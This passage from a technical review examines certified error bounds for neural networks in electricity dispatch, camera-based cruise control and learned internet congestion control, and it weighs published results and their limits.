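|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator limit exceeded by | 8.2 MW | 149.4 MW | 997.8 MW | 6.7 |
| Line limit exceeded by | 1.35 MW | 15.6 MW | 510.8 MW | 32.7 |
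| Distance from optimal setting (share of the generator's range) | 3.35% | 35.0% | 265.7% | 7.6 |
| Extra cost | 0.00% | 0.2% | 1.6% | 6.5 |

For at least one demand within the permitted range, a generator would have to exceed its limits by nearly a quarter of the grid's maximum load, even though the average results look excellent. Across all seven grids, the worst violations were on average 6.7 times as large as those in the samples. Venzke and colleagues describe the gap as up to one order of magnitude, but their tables show larger ratios of 32.7 for this grid's lines and 37.9 for the distance from the optimum on a 57-bus grid. However, they report that no demand in the range overloads the lines of that 57-bus grid.

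Sampling did much better on a nine-bus grid with only three loads, where it found a violation of 2.5 MW and the true worst case was 2.8 MW. Suppose the worst demand has every load near one end of its range. With three loads, an evenly drawn sample has about an 8 in 1,000 chance of putting every load in the fifth of its range nearest that end, so 100,000 samples include about 800 such demands. With 99 loads, the chance is about $6\times10^{-70}$.

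In 18 of 35 evaluations, the worst generator violation occurred at the slack generator. This generator has to compensate for the errors of all the others, so those errors can add up, as the pixel errors did in the score with 10,000 inputs.

The worst demands lay on the boundary of the training range. Venzke and colleagues tested how much this mattered by bounding the same networks' errors over a narrower range. On the three grids they tested, narrowing the range from 60–100% of maximum load to 68–92% cut every worst case to below 20% of its original value. Some reduction is inevitable because a smaller range contains fewer demands, but a reduction this large means the severe errors are concentrated near the edge. The network has training examples on only one side of the edge, so nothing in its training corrects the direction its output takes as it approaches the boundary. The remedy is to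 train on a wider range of demands than the network will handle in operation.

This remedy is limited at the top of the load range. Venzke and colleagues did not go above 100% of maximum load because the dispatch problem often has no solution there, and a network can't learn correct settings where none exist. The margin is therefore hardest to provide when the grid is most heavily loaded.

### Penalizing the worst case during training

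On a real grid, voltages vary and the equations contain products of voltages and currents. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) compares two neural network designs for this version of the problem on grids of 57 to 793 buses, again with loads between 60% and 100%. The first, a power network, predicts the generators' output and voltage settings, and a conventional solver calculates the state of the rest of the grid. The second, a voltage network, predicts the voltage at every bus, and fixed formulas give all currents, line flows and generator outputs. Bound propagation can be applied to those formulas but not to the solver's iterations, so only the voltage network allows bounds on violations of every kind of limit.

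Training normally penalizes violations on the sampled demands. Giraud and colleagues added a penalty for the certified bound on the violation over the whole range, which they calculated by linear relaxation. For this they also had to enclose the products. If $x$ is at least $x_L$ and $y$ is at least $y_L$, then $(x-x_L)(y-y_L)\ge0$, and multiplying out gives

$$xy\;\ge\;x_L\,y+y_L\,x-x_L\,y_L$$

The right-hand side is linear, and three similar inequalities complete the enclosure. The enclosure tightens as the ranges of $x$ and $y$ shrink. The researchers therefore first trained the network to keep voltages and currents within limits. They added the penalty on generator power, which depends on the products of voltages and currents, only after 300 of 1,000 passes through the data.

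### Checking the result with branch and bound

After training, Giraud and colleagues checked the networks with alpha-beta-CROWN, which, according to Ladner and colleagues, won the verification competition again in 2026. If the first bound leaves a problem undecided, this verifier splits the problem into cases, a method known as branch and bound. For a ReLU network, it picks a unit that could be either active or inactive and treats the two possibilities separately. In each case the unit is linear, so it no longer loosens the bound. The verifier drops a case once its bound meets the requirement and splits the others again.

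Suppose the two-unit network must keep $y$ above 0.55. The linear lower bound of 0.5 is too low to prove this, but splitting on whether $h_2$ is active does. If $h_2$ is active, $y=2x_2\ge0.6$. If it is inactive, $y=x_1+x_2$, which is at least 0.8 anywhere in the box. Both lower bounds exceed 0.55, so the network meets the requirement.

The figure of 0.8 is still loose, because it comes from an input at which $h_2$ would be active. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, found a quick way to use the condition that defines each case. When $h_2$ is inactive, $x_1-x_2$ is at most zero, so adding $\beta(x_1-x_2)$ with any $\beta\ge0$ cannot raise the result:

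$$y\;\ge\;x_1+x_2+\beta\,(x_1-x_2)$$

With $\beta=1$ the right-hand side is $2x_1$, whose minimum is 1.0, the exact worst case for inactive $h_2$. In a large network the verifier uses gradient steps to adjust many such multipliers and the slopes of the lower lines, which are the "alpha" in its name. Every permitted choice gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop at any time. Because these steps run well on graphics processors, the method was up to 1,000 times as fast as branch and bound with linear programs on a common set of image-classification problems.

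Alpha-beta-CROWN is very effective when the range of demands is small. One benchmark in the 2026 competition tests whether a power-flow network keeps its violations within a tolerance when the loads vary slightly around a single known profile. The verifier proved 62 of the 69 properties and refuted six, although the benchmark's designers had chosen the problems so that a simple gradient search would not find a violation.

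Giraud and colleagues used the verifier to cover the full range from 60% to 100%, which is much harder. The verifier only determines whether a violation can exceed a given threshold, so they ran it inside a binary search. If the verifier proves that no violation exceeds the threshold, the search tries a lower one. If it finds a counterexample or runs out of time, the search tries a higher one. The result is the lowest threshold proved, within a limit of 100 seconds for the two smaller grids and 300 seconds for the two larger ones.

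### Better guarantees, but perhaps not better behaviour

The results below are for voltage networks. Violations are in per-unit values, meaning multiples of a reference quantity. The reference is the nominal voltage for voltage and 100 MW for power in these test grids.

| | 118 buses, no penalty | 118 buses, with penalty | 793 buses, no penalty | 793 buses, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost optimality (100% = conventional solver) | 99.9% | 98.8% | 97.4% | 98.8% |
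| Speedup over conventional solver | 10,754× | 10,754× | 60,397× | 60,397× |
| Worst generator violation in 5,000 test demands | 1.21 | 1.48 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Certified bound, generator violation | 70.98 | 2.32 | 3,820 | 4.66 |
| Certified bound, voltage violation | 1.32 | 0.38 | 53.0 | 0.35 |
| Certified bound, line violation | 8.25 | 0.61 | 38.33 | 2.12 |

The penalty lowered optimality by at most two percentage points, on the 300-bus grid, and optimality rose on the 793-bus grid. Training the largest voltage network took 28 hours instead of 20. The networks run as fast as before, because the penalty changes only the values of their weights.

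The certified bounds fell sharply, and on the 57-bus grid the bound on line violations reached zero. But these are upper bounds, and the true worst cases may be lower by an unknown amount. Without the penalty, the bound on the 793-bus grid is 382,000 MW, about 29 times the grid's entire nominal load, which reflects the looseness of the bound more than the neural network's behavior.

The true worst case for generators on the 118-bus grid is somewhere between 1.21 and 70.98 without the penalty, and between 1.48 and 2.32 with it. These ranges overlap, as they do in every comparison that Giraud and colleagues report, so we can't tell from these figures whether the penalty made the networks' worst mistakes smaller. It did allow tighter bounds to be proved, which helps an operator who requires proof before deployment even if the worst mistakes are no smaller.

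The power networks were slower, at 40 to 140 times the speed of the conventional solver, and their optimality did not change with the penalty. Their certified bounds on generator violations fell by between 44% and 89%. (The paper gives the smallest reduction as 55%, which does not match its own table.)

Several of the remaining bounds are too high for use on a real grid. A voltage that can exceed its limit by 0.35 of its nominal value is unacceptable. Generator violations are easier to fix, because the operator can cut any setting back to its limit, but then generation may no longer match demand. In an experiment in *Rethinking Neural Width for Alternating Current Optimal Power Flow Proxies* (2026), this clipping removed every limit violation but reduced the average error in the power balance only from 0.0485 to 0.0399 per unit. The same paper recommends compact networks, since the computation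 required for branch and bound grows rapidly with width.

The limits that Giraud and colleagues certified also leave out the power balance. The voltages that a network predicts satisfy the physical equations for a slightly different demand from the real one. On the 793-bus grid, the average match at individual loads was 89.5% for active power, the part that does useful work, and the penalty reduced it to 84.9%. When the operator applies the predicted generator settings to the real demand, the grid will settle at different voltages from those in the proof. *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model* (2026) searches for inputs that cause this kind of failure in a related network, so that the predicted state respects a limit but the solution of the true equations does not.

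### What the offline proof saves, and where it ends

For a single known demand, an operator could check the network's settings directly, without a proof. Some of the methods that Liu and colleagues compare do this and call a conventional solver if the settings break a limit. On an AC grid, however, the check requires a power-flow calculation, which is the main reason the power networks are at most 140 times as fast as the conventional solver, while the voltage networks are up to 60,397 times as fast. A sufficiently tight proof over the whole range of demands would make the check unnecessary and preserve the larger speedup.

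In operation, the system would only have to compare each load with the two ends of the certified range and use the conventional solver if any load is outside it. This precaution is essential because a network's error can rise sharply under conditions unlike those it was trained on. When Liu and colleagues tested networks under heavy, congested load, which was absent from training, the prediction error of the top-ranked AC network on the 118-bus grid rose from 0.306% to 87.063%.

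The guarantee also no longer applies if the grid changes, even if every load stays in range. Venzke and colleagues assume a fixed set of lines, and losing one changes the matrix used to calculate the flows on the others. At their average of 4.8 minutes per network, repeating the proof for each of the 186 possible single-line failures on the 118-bus grid would take about 15 hours. Covering every pair of failures would take 57 days, not counting the time to train networks that can handle them.

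## Camera-based cruise control: bounding perception error before deployment

A car that follows another by camera has to estimate the distance from an image that may be slightly wrong. Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, argue that such a system must be certified before deployment. They say that certifying each image as it arrives takes too long in most practical systems, even with loose bounds. It also covers only the current image, while a safety engineer may need to know that the car won't collide in the next three seconds.

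Everett and colleagues could compute bounds for the pedestrian-avoidance robot in 1.85 milliseconds mostly because its network is small, with only 128 ReLUs and two uncertain inputs. The camera network in the cruise control study is larger. It has five layers and reads 3,456 pixel values, any of which may be wrong. Three of the layers are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image.

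Lütjens and colleagues expected the time to compute bounds to grow in proportion to network size, and so to stay low on larger networks. Even at that rate, a network with 5,824 ReLUs, the largest for which Wang and colleagues give a size, would need about 84 of the 100 milliseconds between camera images. In a fully connected network the time can grow faster, because back-substitution starts again from every hidden unit whose range it needs. Doubling the width of every layer multiplies the arithmetic for a forward pass by about four and for the bounds by about eight.

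Interval bound propagation would still be fast enough, but its bounds are usually too loose to be useful on a deep network that was not trained for it. Wang and colleagues' claim about speed is therefore plausible for bounds tight enough to prove something, though they give no timings to support it. Their point about future images holds regardless of speed.

### The run-time check they proposed first

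A year earlier, *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proposed a check during operation that does look ahead. It first bounds the network's output over all images close to the observed one, which gives a limit $\eta$ on the error in the estimated state, such as a position or speed. It then calculates every state the system could reach over the next few steps and checks that none is unsafe.

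For a linear system whose controller multiplies the estimated state by a matrix $K$, each set of reachable states follows from the previous one:

$$X_{k+1}=(A+BK)\,X_k\;\oplus\;(-BK)\,[-\eta,\eta]\;\oplus\;E\,W$$

The matrices $A$ and $B$ describe how the state and the control input affect the next state, and $E\,W$ contains the effects of outside disturbances. The symbol $\oplus$ means adding every element of one set to every element of the other.

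The bound $\eta$ must hold at every step, including for future images. If it covers only images near the current one, the proof must also show that the camera will record only such images over those steps. The method also assumes that the network is perfectly accurate on clean images.

The 2021 paper tests the two halves of the method separately. The first test bounded the output of a small network that judges whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. With pixel errors of up to 0.01, the largest error bound over 100 images was 0.29, on an output that ranged from −0.09 to 1.19. The second test used an electric motor whose speed and current both had to stay between −0.5 and 0.5. With an estimation error of up to 0.05, the method proved three of four controllers safe for the next 15 steps, or 0.3 seconds. An error of 0.1 was too large for one of these three.

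The error bound in the digit test is therefore 23% of the output's range. The motor tolerated an error of 5% of its safe range but not 10%, so a combined proof would have failed at those proportions.

### Every pair of similar images

The later method uses global robustness. A network $F$ with one output is $(\delta,\varepsilon)$-globally robust on an input domain $X$ if

$$\|\hat x-x\|_\infty\le\delta\;\Longrightarrow\;|F(\hat x)-F(x)|\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{for all }x,\hat x\in X$$

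The left-hand condition is that no input differs by more than $\delta$ between $x$ and $\hat x$. Unlike in local robustness, both images vary, so one value of $\varepsilon$ covers every image the camera may record.

The electricity dispatch proofs also covered a whole domain, but they needed only one copy of the network. To find the largest difference between two outputs, the solver needs two copies, which doubles the number of ReLUs that may be on or off. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) write in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* that global robustness tools must reason about two runs at once, and that this is why they handle much smaller networks than local robustness tools.

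The definition must change for classifiers, because two nearly identical inputs can always lie on opposite sides of a class boundary. Athavale and colleagues require the network to give both inputs the same class only if it is confident about both. Their tool verified networks with up to 500 ReLUs, while the previous tool had reached 15. The cruise control study can use the original definition because a distance estimate has no class boundaries.

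### Linking the two copies

Katz and colleagues had already proposed placing two copies of a network side by side, with a constraint that keeps their inputs close together. A mixed-integer program can then find the largest difference between the outputs exactly, but its running time can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs. Wang and colleagues add a variable at every hidden unit for the difference between its values in the two copies. These variables don't change the exact answer, but they do affect the result when we replace the exact program with a faster, looser one.

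The two-unit network from the first section, $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, shows why. If both inputs lie between −1 and 1 and each differs by up to 0.1 between the copies, $y$ can differ by at most 0.2, because the absolute values of its slopes in $x_1$ and $x_2$ sum to at most 2 whichever units are active.

Suppose we bound each copy separately. Each output lies between −2 and 2, so we can conclude only that they differ by at most 4. This bound ignores that the two inputs are close.

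We can instead track the differences between the copies. Both $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$ can differ by at most 0.2. A ReLU never enlarges a difference or reverses its sign, so each hidden unit also differs by at most 0.2, and the output by at most 0.4.

Two lines tighten this further. If the difference $\Delta z$ at the input of a ReLU lies in $[l,u]$, with $l\le0\le u$, the difference $\Delta h$ at its output satisfies

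$$\frac{l\,(u-\Delta z)}{u-l}\;\le\;\Delta h\;\le\;\frac{u\,(\Delta z-l)}{u-l}$$

The lines hold for every value of $z$ itself, which makes them suitable for a whole domain. With $l=-0.2$ and $u=0.2$, they become $0.5\,\Delta z-0.1$ and $0.5\,\Delta z+0.1$. Using the upper line for the first unit and the lower line for the second, we get

$$\Delta y\;\le\;0.5\,(\Delta z_1-\Delta z_2)+0.2\;=\;\Delta x_2+0.2\;\le\;0.3$$

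The bound has fallen from 4 to 0.3, and the true value is 0.2. In a similar small network that Wang and colleagues work through, relaxing the two copies separately gives a range 10.9 times as wide as the true one, while relaxing the differences between the copies gives a range 1.38 times as wide.

They also divide the network into overlapping pieces. For each unit, the program includes only the last few layers before it (three for the image networks). It calculates the ranges of the unit's value and of its difference, which become limits for the pieces that follow. The number of these small problems grows only in proportion to the number of units.

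Finally, the method keeps an exact on-off variable for the ReLUs where the relaxation could be most inaccurate, 30 per layer in the image networks. All other ReLUs use the lines. Only the exact ReLUs contribute to the exponential part of the running time.

### How large a network it can handle

Wang and colleagues compared their method with Reluplex and with the exact mixed-integer program on networks that predict a car's fuel consumption. They had no exact answer for the larger networks, which classify handwritten digits, so they used a gradient attack to search for bad perturbations around every image in the dataset. A follow-up paper, *A Tool for Neural Network Global Robustness Certification and Training* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), applied the same method to networks for small colour photographs. The table shows one output per network.

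| Network | ReLUs | Reluplex | Exact program | Linked copies | Worst change known | Certified bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel consumption | 16 | 8 h | 0.8 s | 1 s | 0.0496 (exact) | 0.0653 |
| Fuel consumption | 32 | over 24 h | 74 s | 5 s | 0.0481 (exact) | 0.0673 |
| Fuel consumption | 64 | over 24 h | over 24 h | 50 s | 0.0452 (attack) | 0.0731 |
| Digits | 1,416 | – | – | 4.8 h | 0.347 (attack) | 0.578 |
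| Digits | 5,824 | – | – | 3.5 h | 0.519 (attack) | 1.521 |
| Photographs | 6,352 | – | – | 5.7 h | 0.817 (attack) | 291 |
| Photographs | 10,816 | – | – | 31 h | 1.136 (attack) | 1,287 |

The new method handles networks with more than 5,000 ReLUs in under five hours, while the exact methods fail at 64. Its bounds for the digit networks are less than three times the worst change that the attack found.

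The smaller photograph network has only 9% more ReLUs than the largest digit network and one more convolutional layer, and the permitted pixel change was about an eighth as large. Yet its certified bound is 356 times the change found by attack. A newer version of the tool, which runs on a graphics processor and splits cases by the sign of a difference, took 28 hours to lower the bound from 1,287 to only 848. Adding the bound to the training objective reduced it to 56, but accuracy on new photographs fell from 75.6% to 69.4%.

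Verification over large image domains is still difficult. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* a tool that settled 319 of 817 global robustness problems, with time limits between seven minutes and two hours. The networks had 305 to 9,518 neurons. In the image problems, the "global" domain was a box of at most 12 brightness steps around a single image, which covers far less than a camera on a road could record.

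### From two brightness steps to a safe distance

In the cruise control study, a simulated car follows another at a target distance of 1.2 and a target speed of 0.4, in the simulator's units. It is safe while the distance stays between 0.5 and 1.9 and its own speed between 0.1 and 0.7. The lead car may drive at any speed between 0.2 and 0.6. Every 100 milliseconds the network estimates the distance $\hat d$ from a colour image of 24 by 48 pixels, and a simple rule sets the acceleration from this estimate and the speed $v$:

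$$u=0.3617\,(\hat d-1.2)-0.8582\,(v-0.4)$$

An attacker may change each pixel by up to 2/255, or two brightness steps. Wang and colleagues certify that this moves the distance estimate by at most 0.0568. The network is also inaccurate on clean images, by up to 0.0730 on the dataset. The total error is at most the sum of the two:

$$|\hat d-d|\;\le\;0.0568+0.0730\;=\;0.1298$$

Whether the car stays safe despite this error depends on how the error builds up over time. A car can be in a safe state now but have no way to remain in one. For example, if it is at a distance of 0.5 and still closing in, it will be unsafe at the next step whatever the controller does.

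The proof therefore needs a control invariant set, which is a set of states that the car cannot leave under its controller as long as every disturbance stays within its limits. If the set lies inside the safe region, a car that starts in it stays safe indefinitely. *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases* (2018) describes the largest such set as the winning positions in a game between the controller and the disturbances. In the cruise control study, the controller's rule already fixes its moves.

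For a linear rule, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Opportunistic Intermittent Control with Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems*, give a formula:

$$X_I=\alpha\,\big(W\oplus(A+BK)W\oplus\dots\oplus(A+BK)^nW\big)$$

Here $W$ contains every effect that the disturbances can have on the car's state in one step, and $(A+BK)^kW$ contains what remains of those effects $k$ steps later. The factor $\alpha$, slightly above 1, makes up for ending the sum after $n$ steps. Using a set of this kind, Wang and colleagues find that the car is always safe if the distance error stays within 0.14. Since 0.1298 is below this limit, they conclude that the system is safe.

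We can redo the calculation with the paper's model after correcting one factor. The model adds the lead car's full speed difference to the distance at every step, but a step lasts only a tenth of a second, so the factor should be 0.1 instead of 1. The table gives the largest deviation from the target that each disturbance can cause if it takes the worst sign at every step.

| Source of deviation | Distance (limit 0.7) | Own speed (limit 0.3) |
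|---|---|---|
| Lead car's changing speed | 0.535 | 0.217 |
| Distance error of up to 0.1298 | 0.141 | 0.075 |
| Inaccuracy of the motion model | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| Total | 0.690 | 0.298 |

Both totals are within their limits, so the conclusion holds. But the speed total is close to its limit, and by this calculation the distance error can be only about 0.133, not the published 0.14. That reduces the margin from 0.010 to 0.003. The published figure may leave out the last source of deviation, since the result without it is 0.143.

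### Simulated attacks

Wang and colleagues also attacked the car's camera images in simulation, using the fast gradient sign method. With perturbations at the assumed limit of 2/255, the distance error never exceeded 0.14 in more than 1,000 minutes of driving, and the car was always safe. At 5/255, the error sometimes exceeded 0.14, but the car still never reached an unsafe state. At 10/255, the car reached an unsafe state in about 17% of the simulations.

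The result at 5/255 is consistent with the proof, because an error above 0.14 removes the guarantee but causes an accident only if the lead car also behaves badly at the wrong moments. An attacker who timed the errors to build up, as in the cart-pole attack, might do more damage than one who alters each image separately, so the simulations don't show how far a perturbation can exceed 2/255 before the car is in danger.

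### A proof with measured numbers in it

The bound of 0.0568 is certified, but 0.0730 is only the largest error measured on a dataset. If a new image produced a clean error of more than 0.083, just 14% above the measured maximum, the total would exceed 0.14 and the proof would no longer apply. With a tolerance of 0.133, an error 4% above the measured maximum would be enough.

The network was trained on 100,000 images. If its error had been measured on 100,000 new images, drawn from the same conditions as the drive, the $3/n$ rule would give 95% confidence that fewer than 3 in 100,000 images produce an error above 0.0730. At ten images a second, that still allows one every 56 minutes. If the 0.0730 comes from the training images, even this limit doesn't hold, because a network tends to be more accurate on images it was trained on.

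The limits on the motion model's inaccuracy, 0.0005 in distance and 0.00003 in speed per step, come from simulations. A real car on a slope or in wind would probably exceed them, and in the table above, an increase of less than a third would use up the remaining speed margin. The proof also assumes that the car's own speed is known exactly and that the lead car never drives slower than 0.2, so it doesn't cover a lead car that stops.

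Another assumption is that each image lies within the image domain, a box with a lower and an upper limit for each pixel. The certificate does not cover images outside it. This assumption is easy to check in operation, because comparing 3,456 pixel values with their limits takes very little time. The clean error cannot be checked this way, because that would require knowing the true distance.

The 2021 paper had left out the network's own inaccuracy because bounding it is "very challenging". *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* attempts it for a simpler task. In that work, Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) estimate a camera's position and angle relative to a flat object of known shape, such as a traffic sign. They can calculate the ideal black-and-white image for any camera pose, so they test the network on a regular grid of poses and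 add an allowance for the gaps:

$$\text{error}\;\le\;\epsilon+(\delta+\eta)\,(L_1L_2+1)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest error on the grid, and $\eta$ is the grid spacing. $L_1$ limits how fast the image changes with the pose, and $L_2$ limits how fast the network's estimate changes with the image. $\delta$ is the largest distance between two poses that produce the same image.

The cruise control study's dataset has no such allowance for images that fall between the ones it contains. But Santa Cruz and colleagues still rely on sampling for one number, $\delta$, which they estimate from a finite set of poses. The formula also needs an object whose image can be predicted from geometry, and other objects in view require a separate filtering step.

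Another approach includes a model of the camera in the proof, so the verifier considers only images that the model can produce, instead of every combination of pixel values within fixed limits. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) takes this approach because limits on individual pixels describe many real effects poorly. If a camera shifts slightly, for example, pixels along every edge in the scene may change by far more than two brightness steps, but they change together.

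Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, trained a small network to generate the camera image from the car's state and a few physical conditions, such as the lighting. They then verified this network, the controller and the car's motion together. On an emergency braking task with colour images, which nobody had verified before, they either proved safety or found a nearby unsafe run for over 80% of the starting states. The guarantee applies to a real car only as far as the generated images match those from its camera, which they assessed on held-out images.

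## Internet congestion control: bounds during training and operation

The cruise control proof needed a model of how the car moves. A computer sending data over the internet has no comparable model of its path, because the available capacity depends on other people's traffic and can change within a fraction of a second. The sender can only measure how long its packets take and how many get lost. A program called a congestion controller uses these measurements to decide how much to send.

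A congestion controller sets the congestion window, which limits how much unacknowledged data the sender may have in flight. A window that is too small leaves part of the link's capacity unused. If the window is too large, the extra packets queue at the slowest link on the path and delay everything behind them. Once the queue is full, the router drops packets.

TCP Cubic, a widely used hand-designed algorithm, reacts mainly to lost packets, so it tends to let long queues build up. Orca is a learned controller that corrects Cubic. At regular intervals, a neural network with two layers of 256 units reads the recent throughput, losses and delays and outputs a number $a$ between −1 and 1, which rescales the window that Cubic proposes:

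$$W=2^{2a}\;W_{\text{Cubic}}$$

The network can therefore cut the proposed window to a quarter or quadruple it. Between these corrections, Cubic keeps making fine adjustments on its own. Orca was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward that rises with throughput and falls with delay and packet loss.

### When the measured delay is slightly wrong

Delay measurements are never exact. Receivers may hold back acknowledgements, for example, and acknowledgements can queue on the way back. In *C3*, Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024) added random errors of up to 5% to the queueing delay that Orca observed. On one artificial trace (a record of how a link's capacity changes over time), Orca used the link reasonably well with exact readings. With the errors, it kept the window small even when the delay was close to its minimum, and left much of the link idle.

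Across 22 traces, the errors reduced Orca's use of the available bandwidth by up to 18%. On some traces they improved its performance, apparently because they moved it away from a bad decision. Orca could also fail with exact readings. On another trace, Cubic calculated a window of more than 100 packets to fill the link, and Orca repeatedly cut it to below 50.

Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *CCLab*, found a much smaller effect in an independent test. They trained an adversary to choose errors in the minimum round-trip time, another delay measurement that Orca uses. Orca's average bandwidth use fell only from 81.4% to 80.5% with errors of up to 5%, and to 73.7% with errors of up to 50%. The bandwidth use of BBR, a hand-designed algorithm that relies on the same measurement, fell from 81.5% to 76.9% with the smaller errors and to 66.8% with the larger ones. The collapse that Yang and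 colleagues observed therefore seems to depend on the trace and on which measurement is wrong.

### Two properties, and how little they require

*C3* trains Orca's network to satisfy a stated property and checks the property with certified bounds. Yang and colleagues trained separate controllers for two properties.

The robustness property requires that an error of up to 5% in the measured delay change the window by at most 1%. The window depends exponentially on the network's output $a$, so $a$ may rise by no more than $\tfrac12\log_2 1.01\approx0.0072$, which is a tight limit given that its full range has a width of 2.

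The performance property uses queueing delays scaled from 0 to 1. If all recent delays are above 0.75, the window must not grow, and if they are all below 0.25, it must not shrink.

A useless controller could satisfy either property. If the network always outputs zero, the sender runs plain Cubic. Cubic's proposal doesn't depend on the measured delay, so the robustness property holds perfectly. A window that never changes satisfies both parts of the performance property. Training therefore has to combine the certificate with the ordinary reward for throughput and low delay.

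The certificates are also local. They cover a range of delay readings, with throughput, losses and all other inputs fixed at the values observed at that moment.

### Cutting the input range into pieces

Yang and colleagues calculate the bounds by interval propagation, which is fast enough to run at every training step. They tighten the bounds by splitting the input range into pieces and bounding each piece separately.

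A network with one input $d$, the measured delay, is enough to show the effect:

$$a=\mathrm{ReLU}(d)-\mathrm{ReLU}(0.9\,d)$$

Let the reading be 1, with an error of up to 5%. Both units are active, so $a=0.1\,d$, and the error can change $a$ by at most 0.005. That is within the limit of 0.0072, so the robustness property holds. Interval propagation, however, adds up the errors of the two units instead of cancelling them:

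| Pieces | Largest change in $a$ | Change in the window | Share of the certified range that is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.095 | −12.3% to +14.1% | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.023 | −3.1% to +3.2% | 0.38 |
| 50 | 0.0068 | −0.9% to +0.9% | 1 |
| True values | 0.005 | −0.7% to +0.7% | |

Only the bound with 50 pieces proves the property. *C3* uses 50 pieces to evaluate a finished controller, but only five during training, because each piece needs its own calculation at every step. Training ran at 29.6 epochs per second without certificates, 17.7 with one piece, 6.2 with five and 3.4 with ten.

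Cutting works this well because the example has a single uncertain number. Orca's network reads several recent delays, and cutting each of $k$ delays into 50 ranges would produce $50^k$ boxes, or 125,000 for three delays. The robustness property avoids this by applying the same percentage error to all the delays, which leaves one number to cut. But random errors often differ from one reading to the next. If the pieces follow that definition, the certificate does not cover every case in which one reading is 5% too high and the next is 5% too low.

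### Partial credit for a property that fails

A plain certificate gives the training algorithm very little to learn from. Early in training almost every check fails, and a controller that narrowly fails gets the same result as one that fails badly. Yang and colleagues therefore turn the certificate into a score between 0 and 1:

$$D=\frac{\text{length of the part of the certified range that the property allows}}{\text{length of the certified range}}$$

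The score is 1 when the whole certified range is allowed, which proves the property for that piece, and 0 when none of it is. In the last column of the table, the small network's score rises from 0.08 to 1 although the network stays the same, so a low score can come from a loose bound as well as from bad behaviour. A score of 0.38 doesn't mean the property holds for 38% of errors, since in the example it holds for all of them.

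The score also does not reflect some small improvements, because $D$ is 0 whenever the certified range lies completely outside the allowed one, however far apart the two are.

The training reward mixes this score with Orca's original reward $R$:

$$(1-\lambda)\,R+\lambda D,\qquad \lambda=0.25$$

When Orca was trained without the extra term, its score on the performance property fell as its original reward rose. A larger weight $\lambda$ on the term makes the controller more conservative. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.25 to 0.5 reduced queueing delay by 32% but also reduced bandwidth use by 8.2%, and at 0.75 the reductions were 42% and 10.1%.

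The number of pieces also changed what the controller learned. With one piece, the 95th-percentile queueing delay (the level exceeded only 5% of the time) was 1.88 times as high as with five. With ten pieces, it was 27% lower than with five, but the controller again used somewhat less of the available bandwidth.

The work later took the name Canopy. *Canopy* (2026), the final paper, calls the graded check "quantitative certification" in its abstract and uses it to guide training and to evaluate controllers on worst-case inputs.

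### Many steps remain uncertified

After training, Yang and colleagues calculated a certificate at every time step of their test runs. A step counts as fully certified only if all 50 pieces pass.

| Property | Fully certified steps with C3 | Comparison with Orca |
|---|---|---|
| 5% delay error changes the window by at most 1% | 44–70% | under 5% for Orca |
| High delay: window does not grow | 50–66% | 2.2–3.6 times Orca's share |
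| Low delay: window does not shrink | 62–71% | 1.8–6.5 times Orca's share |

Training clearly helped, but the robustness property is still not fully certified on 30% to 56% of steps. In a connection that makes 50 decisions, 15 to 28 would lack a full guarantee. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their training only pushes the controller towards the property and may not produce a controller that satisfies it for every input.

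These figures don't measure how often either controller actually breaks the property. As with the power networks trained on a worst-case penalty, training with bounds can make a network easier to certify without improving its behaviour by the same amount. Orca's network wasn't trained this way, so its interval bounds may be very loose. The certificates show only that interval propagation can almost never prove Orca fully robust, although Yang and colleagues conclude that Orca almost never is.

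The noise test is better evidence that behaviour improved. With random errors of up to 5%, bandwidth use fell by at most 2% for the C3 controller trained for robustness and by up to 18% for Orca. Because the errors were random, the test doesn't establish the worst case for either controller.

When the queue at the slowest link was the size of the data needed to keep the path full, the controller trained for the performance property had a 95th-percentile delay 7–38% lower than Orca's. When the queue was five times that size, the delay was 29–78% lower. But on rapidly changing links with long queues, the controller's bandwidth use was 7.5% lower, because it waited for the queue to drain before sending more.

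Chen and colleagues found a different balance between bandwidth use and delay. Without any attack, Canopy used 94% of the bandwidth on their traces and Orca 81%, but Canopy's average queueing delay was 19 milliseconds, compared with Orca's 4. They may have tested a controller trained for the other property, or the two groups' versions of Orca may differ. In any case, the lower delay reported for Canopy was measured on one trained controller and can't be assumed for others trained by this method.

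### What a fallback could and could not do

The *C3* tests used certificates to compare controllers. A system in operation could also switch to a fallback when a certificate fails. In Orca, an obvious candidate is Cubic, which is already built in and takes control when $a=0$.

The calculation appears to need little compute. Bounding 50 pieces takes about as much arithmetic as 100 forward passes. Orca's network has about 65,000 weights between its two hidden layers, so a check needs roughly seven million multiplications, which should take about a millisecond on one processor core. A server with thousands of connections would have to repeat the check for each one.

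The effect on behaviour is harder to accept because, at the certification rates above, Cubic would control 30% to 56% of the steps and the sender would lose much of the benefit of a learned controller.

Switching can also break the property that the certificate is meant to protect. Suppose the check passes at the true delay, and the learned controller sets a window twice the size of Cubic's. A delay reading 2% higher might fail the check, and the system would then use Cubic's window. This small measurement error would halve the window, even though the learned network at the true reading and Cubic on its own would both pass the robustness test. Moving gradually between the two windows would reduce the jump, but the designer would have to certify the combined controller, including the switch.

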